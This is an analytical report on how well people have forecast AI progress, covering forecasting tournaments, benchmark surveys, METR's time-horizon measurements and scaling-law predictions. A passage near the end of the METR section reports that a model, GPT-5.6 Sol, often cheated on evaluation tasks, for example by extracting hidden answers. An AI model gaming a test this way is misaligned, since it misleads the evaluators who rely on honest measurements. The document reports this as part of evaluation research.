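*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from this contest that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is weak, because Steinhardt inferred their first-year views from informal conversations but had formal predictions in the second year, some made with small payments for accuracy. He suggested that the extra effort explained part of the difference, and that researchers who volunteer to make forecasts may be better at it than those who don't.

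### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those formal predictions came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (One of the institute's summaries swaps these totals, but the full report's breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts.) The main subject was the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100. The institute added shorter-term questions to test whether people who forecast the next few years well have different views about the long run.

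*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for more debate, and everyone then submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

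Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The work was demanding, and one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on the first forecast for a single question about pandemics. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually committed to the subject.

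By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
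| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would score by answering 50% every time. The test is harsh because it includes only things that happened, and the Olympiad question could resolve early only if AI won gold.

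Language models progressed faster than the superforecasters expected, and this caused all four errors. Someone who misjudged that progress would naturally get all four wrong, so the errors are not four separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, but that figure assumes the outcomes were independent.

The experts may have done better partly because they had heard of Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts. In that round, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva scored 50% in 2022. They raised their forecasts in later rounds but remained more cautious than the experts.

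Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but not on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field, a bias that made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

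### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many of its questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work well on both.

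This is therefore weak evidence about how to forecast AI. A rule that assumed no change would have predicted about 50% on MATH for 2024, but a model had already reached 69.6% by mid-2023. Extending a trend would have required deciding what the trend was, when nearly all the progress until then had come from one paper.

Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, roughly the difference between a typical participant and one who beats five in six of the others. The medians still did not outperform trend extrapolation.

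Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others are too low. Suppose a score is 80%, and five people had predicted 50%, 65%, 78%, 90% and 97%. Their average error is about 15 points, but the median is wrong by only 2. If they had instead predicted 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, both their average error and the median's error would be 30 points. On AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, most forecasters erred in the same direction, so combining their answers could not correct the error.

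Discussion did not always improve the forecasts either. After debating, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. A 2023 Planned Obsolescence post described this as baffling, and Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the post checked the tournament's report and found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts during the debate, while the superforecasters had raised theirs a little. In this case, the more sceptical superforecasters were more persuasive than the experts but less accurate.

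### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. It found no clear relationship between accuracy and those estimates, as all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

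Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both camps expect much the same over the next two years, events in those years can't show which camp is right about the rest of the century. Karger and colleagues also suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. This would help explain why four months of paid argument changed so few minds.

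Similarly, two people may agree on next year's coding benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will replace programmers, because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of the job.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, asked its readers to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Participants competed for places on a leaderboard. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they weren't a representative sample of any wider group. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, 73% reported professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to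 an extremely bad outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

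A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches a strong solution by human experts, so scores above 1 are possible. Some people predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks. The benchmark scores are also less exact than they look, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and a major revision of OSWorld in July changed most of its tasks.

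The starting scores changed while people were still answering. About a week after Ajeya Cotra submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and the best on FrontierMath to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was nearly perfect because these errors happened to cancel, which makes it less impressive.

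Many participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, with figures from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is very close to good calibration, but because the ranges cover only five outcomes, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts of separate outcomes would be.

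### Why the coding score fell short and the security score did not

Participants gave three main reasons for expecting a high score on SWE-bench Verified. Models that reason before answering seemed well suited to the benchmark's problems, AI companies were working hard to improve their scores on it, and benchmark scores often rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI considered all three sound and found it slightly puzzling that the score was 81% rather than close to 90%.

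Faulty problems explain only part of this. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed, so a model that solved all the others would still score at least 90%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single model had to solve more problems than all of these models combined.

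The last problems on a benchmark are also usually the hardest. The forecasters expected the best score to rise 16 points in a year from o3's 71.7%, but it rose nine. If flawed problems limit the score to between 90% and 95%, models could gain only 18 to 23 more points. The forecasters expected them to gain 70 to 89% of those points, and they gained about 40 to 50%. AI 2027 had made a similar error when it forecast 85% for mid-2025, so enthusiasm among AI Digest's readers probably does not fully explain the error. The forecast was too high by about 35 of the 500 problems, and Epoch AI thought some of that difference might be chance.

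On Cybench, by contrast, the forecasters guessed too low. Few of those who explained their answers had extended the trend in past scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. But Anthropic reported that its Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried, which gives the 82% in the table. The 20-point error amounts to about eight tasks.

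By the end of 2025, SWE-bench Verified had little room left to measure progress. Solving every sound problem would have raised the score by at most 14 points, and each point is only five problems. A forecaster who knew little about coding agents could have predicted a score between 80% and 95% for 2026 and almost certainly been right. For her new 2026 forecasts, Cotra replaced SWE-bench Verified with METR's time horizons and an index that Epoch AI calculates from 37 benchmarks, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence.

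### Revenue, risk and public concern

The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who finished third overall, predicted about $17 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting point of $4.7 billion that included an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given almost $22 billion from that higher starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Forecasters were also overconfident, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result.

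The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

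The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. Forecasters did reasonably well on the two areas closest to coding and computer use. On biological and similar weapons, many reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving enough help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did so.

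Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but about 0.6% did. The survey's participants overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue. Some of their benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low.

### Whether forecasters improved

Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were clearly closer than those for 2022. To compare them, one can divide the gain that forecasters expected by the gain that occurred. A figure of 100% is exactly right, and a lower one means that they expected too little:

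| Benchmark | Deadline | Expected gain | Actual gain | Expected as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 13% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 13 points | 23.5 points | 56% |
| Cybench | end of 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| OSWorld | end of 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| RE-Bench | end of 2025 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | end of 2025 | 38 points | 38.7 points | 98% |
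| SWE-bench Verified | end of 2025 | 33 points | 25.9 points | 127% |

A shorter time horizon does not explain why the later forecasts were closer, since Steinhardt's first questions also resolved within about a year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is hard to compare with the other two because its forecasters predicted benchmark results about two years ahead, and the Olympiad result came almost three years after their forecasts.

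Better data is a more likely explanation. In 2021 hardly anyone had tried language models on MATH problems, so forecasters had one low score and no trend. By the end of 2024, models had been improving on SWE-bench for a year, and many participants had seen from o3 how fast progress might be over the next few months. The participants also differed. People who read an AI newsletter and expect machines to outperform humans by 2030 are less likely to underestimate progress, whatever their skill as forecasters. Within the 2025 survey, though, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored no better than the others.

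The second year of Steinhardt's contest is the best evidence that people can learn from their mistakes, because he forecast the same benchmarks over about the same period and was much more accurate than before. But Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same surprising results, and their MMLU forecast was wrong again. Following AI research seems to have mattered more than practice.

AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, but the improvement may not last. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, Cotra's time-horizon forecast for the end of the year already seemed clearly too cautious. The 2025 survey's revenue question also gives reason for doubt, because participants knew a great deal about the technology but still greatly underestimated demand for it, as OpenAI employees had when they guessed how many people would try ChatGPT.

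## Extending measured trends

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend instead of relying on opinion. OpenAI did this when it predicted GPT-4's HumanEval results from those of smaller models. Other researchers have since tried to forecast coding agents' abilities in a similar way, with mixed results.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI started with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers put more computing power into training. For computing power C, OpenAI fitted the curve

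$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power a developer used. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after training began, and it turned out to be highly accurate.

A loss figure doesn't tell anyone whether a program will work, so OpenAI also predicted the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. Pass rates roughly followed the rule

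$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here E_P is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and large for one that rarely does.

Suppose the left side halves whenever computing power grows tenfold. If it starts at 4, it falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who saw only the 2% might dismiss the approach, although the same rule gives 61% after a thousandfold increase in computing power.

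The rule works only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and made a separate prediction for each group.

OpenAI extended the curve unusually far, over a thousandfold increase in computing power. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested similar forecasts on another set of models and found them useful only over about a hundredfold increase. When the forecasts were based on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI had built its training methods to behave predictably at different scales, which probably helped.

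The method could not have shown which new abilities would matter. OpenAI could predict HumanEval scores because small models could already solve some of the benchmark's problems. In 2022 there was no comparable benchmark for repairing a large program over several hours, and small models would have scored zero on one. OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

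Outsiders can rarely use this method, because AI companies no longer publish how much computing power they use. Most forecasters have plotted results against release dates instead.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, whose time horizons the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked to predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates these horizons.

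METR first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands). In a task that takes about an hour, the person must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, they must make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

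METR then timed skilled professionals on these tasks, in over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, because one very slow attempt raises a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length.

Next, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, inside a scaffold, and recorded every run as a success or a failure. It fitted a curve to each model's results:

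$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. Fitting the curve to the results gives h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The number β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 1 hour and β = 0.86, the chance of success is 80% on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task.

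Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. On such a plot, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with that horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on each task varies. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

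The people METR timed were also new to the projects. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

### One measure, several doubling times

METR's data supports several doubling times, depending on which models and tasks one includes:

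| Estimate | Models' release dates | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 212 days |
| First paper, March 2025 | from 2024 | about 118 days |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | from 2023 | 130.8 days |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | from 2024 | 88.6 days |

The current version of the paper gives 207 days instead of 212, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

A forecaster's choice of doubling time matters much more than the exact starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, about eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be about seven months later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. The paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029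 on the long-run trend. On the trend since 2024, it could come in 2027 or even late 2026.

Changing the tasks can also change the doubling time. For version 1.1, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

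### A forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra had to choose among these trends when she published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon at the time was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She expected METR to struggle to measure horizons that long.

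If a horizon starts at five hours and doubles every d months, then after a year it is

$$H = 5 \times 2^{12/d}$$

In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she later worked through the three doubling times she could have used:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to 2025 | about 16 hours |
| 118 days | from 2024 | about 43 hours |
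| 3.5 months | 2025 only | about 54 hours |

She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the figure to 24 in case the recent faster pace continued. Her median was therefore much closer to the long-run trend than to either recent one, and both recent trends gave figures above her 80th percentile.

She had also started the calculation in January, about five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Counting those weeks raises the three results to about 19, 53 and 68 hours. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published the doubling time of 88.6 days, at which five hours would grow to 87 within a year. METR's data could have supported any of these figures.

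Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12. By February, more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the year had apparently happened. In March she guessed that agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

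The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of this range is about the same as version 1.1's estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is 12 times as high. The improvement was more certain than this range implies, because METR tests both models on the same tasks, so an error in the tasks tends to move both estimates in the same direction. The individual results are easier to interpret than the interval. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four on all six attempts. Cotra's forecast was very probably too low, but nobody could say by how much.

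### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. None of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and by February the best models were solving most of the long ones. Estimates for those models therefore depend heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success.

In March 2026, METR recalculated the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in several ways:

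| Change to the analysis | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the lengths of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the first row, giving the model extra successes lowers its 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Under the fitted curve, a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but Opus 4.6 occasionally did. Those failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Without them, the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

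This may partly explain why the two horizons diverged. According to METR's data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. A company deciding how much work to hand over without review should probably pay more attention to the increase in the 80% horizon.

The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from five machine learning engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspected that the drop simply reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result.

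The task lengths are another weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

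Doubling times are less sensitive to these choices. If every task took humans half as long as METR estimated, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

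An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had a horizon of an hour. Some of that growth probably reflects the similar difficulty of tasks in this range, so it is a doubtful guide to growth at longer horizons.

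By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Cotra's median and both recent trend lines were already in that range. In June, METR also had difficulty measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, for example by extracting a hidden answer. METR (2026) reported that the model's estimated horizon changed by more than a factor of 20 depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success, and considered none of the estimates robust.

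METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Its title described AI abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Because the tasks have changed, it may never be clear whether Cotra's forecast was accurate.

### Ten tasks instead of one number

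Cotra had also made ten forecasts in January about particular tasks, which don't depend on METR's curve. In each of five areas, she chose a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August she scored them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol:

| Area | 80% forecast | By August | 20% forecast | By August |
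|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | close | Make a short film fit for a festival | not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
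| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | done | Write a paper for a top journal | ambiguous |

AI progress in mathematics was far ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. She rated the journal paper forecast as ambiguous because some people doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself, but she thought AI had met it in spirit. Logistics and video were roughly on schedule, and both kinds of game task were somewhat ahead.

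Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities don't look too low. They imply that AI would be able to do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it could already do three or four by mid-August. If the journal paper counts as done and nothing else changed by the end of the year, her Brier score would be 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. If AI also managed the birthday party and the four-minute video, her score would be 0.10.

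Some of the verdicts also depend on judgment. Cotra thought every component AI needed to organise a birthday party seemed to exist, but she knew of no documented case of AI doing so. Fable thought this had probably happened without publicity, while Sol thought it probably had not happened. Cotra also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

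In January, she also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached that total by July.

### From release date to benchmark score

A more formal attempt to forecast coding agents appeared in February 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two steps. They first predicted how the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, would rise over time. These are Elo ratings, like those of chess players. They then predicted benchmark scores from the ratings:

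$$\text{rating} = c \times \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(e_1 \times \text{rating} + f)}}$$

The constants c, d, e₁ and f come from fitting past data. The ratings follow a straight line, and the scores follow an S-shaped curve because a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. A general score calculated from several benchmarks did better than Elo ratings, with an error of 8.2 points, but it was not available for all the leading models. Some of these tests covered predictions only two months ahead, so they don't show how accurate the method would be over a year.

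Its forecasts for January 2026 can be compared with the results at the end of 2025 and with the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high, which is within its usual error. It assumed that scores could approach 100%, and allowing for the benchmark's flawed problems would probably have lowered the forecast. The survey's readers made nearly the same error, so the formal method had no clear advantage here.

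On RE-Bench, the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was much less accurate than those of the survey's readers. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach a score of 1, equal to human experts, around December 2026, about a year later than it did. The actual date fell within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but a range of almost eight years is of little use for planning. They had fitted their curves mostly to models from before o1 and had warned that models trained to reason might progress faster. Many of the survey's readers had just seen what o3 could do and could adjust for it. The RE-Bench comparison is also slightly unfair because the forecast was based on runs in which METR had put little effort into elicitation.

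The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified assumed the best scaffolds available. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues expected only 54%. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. That difference was larger than the gain they expected from another year of improvement in the models. A trend drawn through scores from different scaffolds therefore partly reflects how much effort people put into the scaffolds.

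### Reasons for a trend to bend

OpenAI used the same training method for every model on its curve, so it had good reason to expect GPT-4 to fit the curve too. By contrast, people who extend METR's trend rely on models from several companies whose training methods keep changing. The reasoning models of late 2024 were trained differently from earlier models, which may explain why horizons have grown faster since.

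*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that this faster growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had achieved much of it by rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. This was easy while reinforcement learning took up a small share of their computing power, but becomes expensive once that share is large. The post also considered that growth could instead speed up if AI became useful enough to accelerate AI research.

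The evidence from late 2026 favours the second possibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

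Time horizons may also become less informative as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a project that would take one person a month. Very long projects may therefore consist mostly of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon would rise suddenly. Sumner's port of Bun, in which many copies of Claude shared the work, is a possible example. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a large project well can itself take months.

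### Tasks that a computer can mark

Computers could score the results of all of METR's original tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Automatic scoring therefore makes progress faster as well as easier to measure, so a trend in measured tasks may overstate progress in other work.

Kwa and colleagues tried to check this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than eight. They thought writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

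However, agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks that take less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some evidence that messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point. It doesn't show whether the trend holds for research papers or most people's jobs, which are messier than anything in the test.

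The November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that horizons on some automatically checkable tasks were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extended the coding trend in early 2025 would have been right to expect AI to complete much longer programming tasks by late 2026, but would have had little basis for predicting whether it could decide which tests were worth building.

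## Experiments that recorded predictions first

Even an exact forecast of which programming tasks AI will be able to do wouldn't tell us how much faster people will work with it. This uplift is hard to observe because a programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't then fix the same bug for the first time without it. Researchers can get around this with a randomized trial, in which they pick at random which people or tasks get AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference in working time is probably due to AI.

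A trial can also test predictions if the researchers ask for them before the work starts. People then can't revise their predictions once they know the result, and a generous grader has little influence because the outcome is a measured time.

### An early trial of GitHub Copilot

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known early trial that measured the outcome but collected people's estimates too late to count as predictions. It ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, and was timed until the server passed 12 tests. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

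Among those who finished, the programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% interval of 21% to 89%. The Copilot group was therefore about 2.3 times as fast. Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster", but that percentage is the reduction in time.

Afterwards, the programmers with Copilot estimated how much it had helped them. The others watched a one-minute video and estimated how much it would have helped. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%. Peng and colleagues count this as an underestimate, and it was a larger one if people meant that Copilot made them 1.35 times as fast. These were not forecasts, because everyone had already finished the task. Since the two averages matched, those who had used Copilot may have been reporting a general impression of the tool rather than their own experience.

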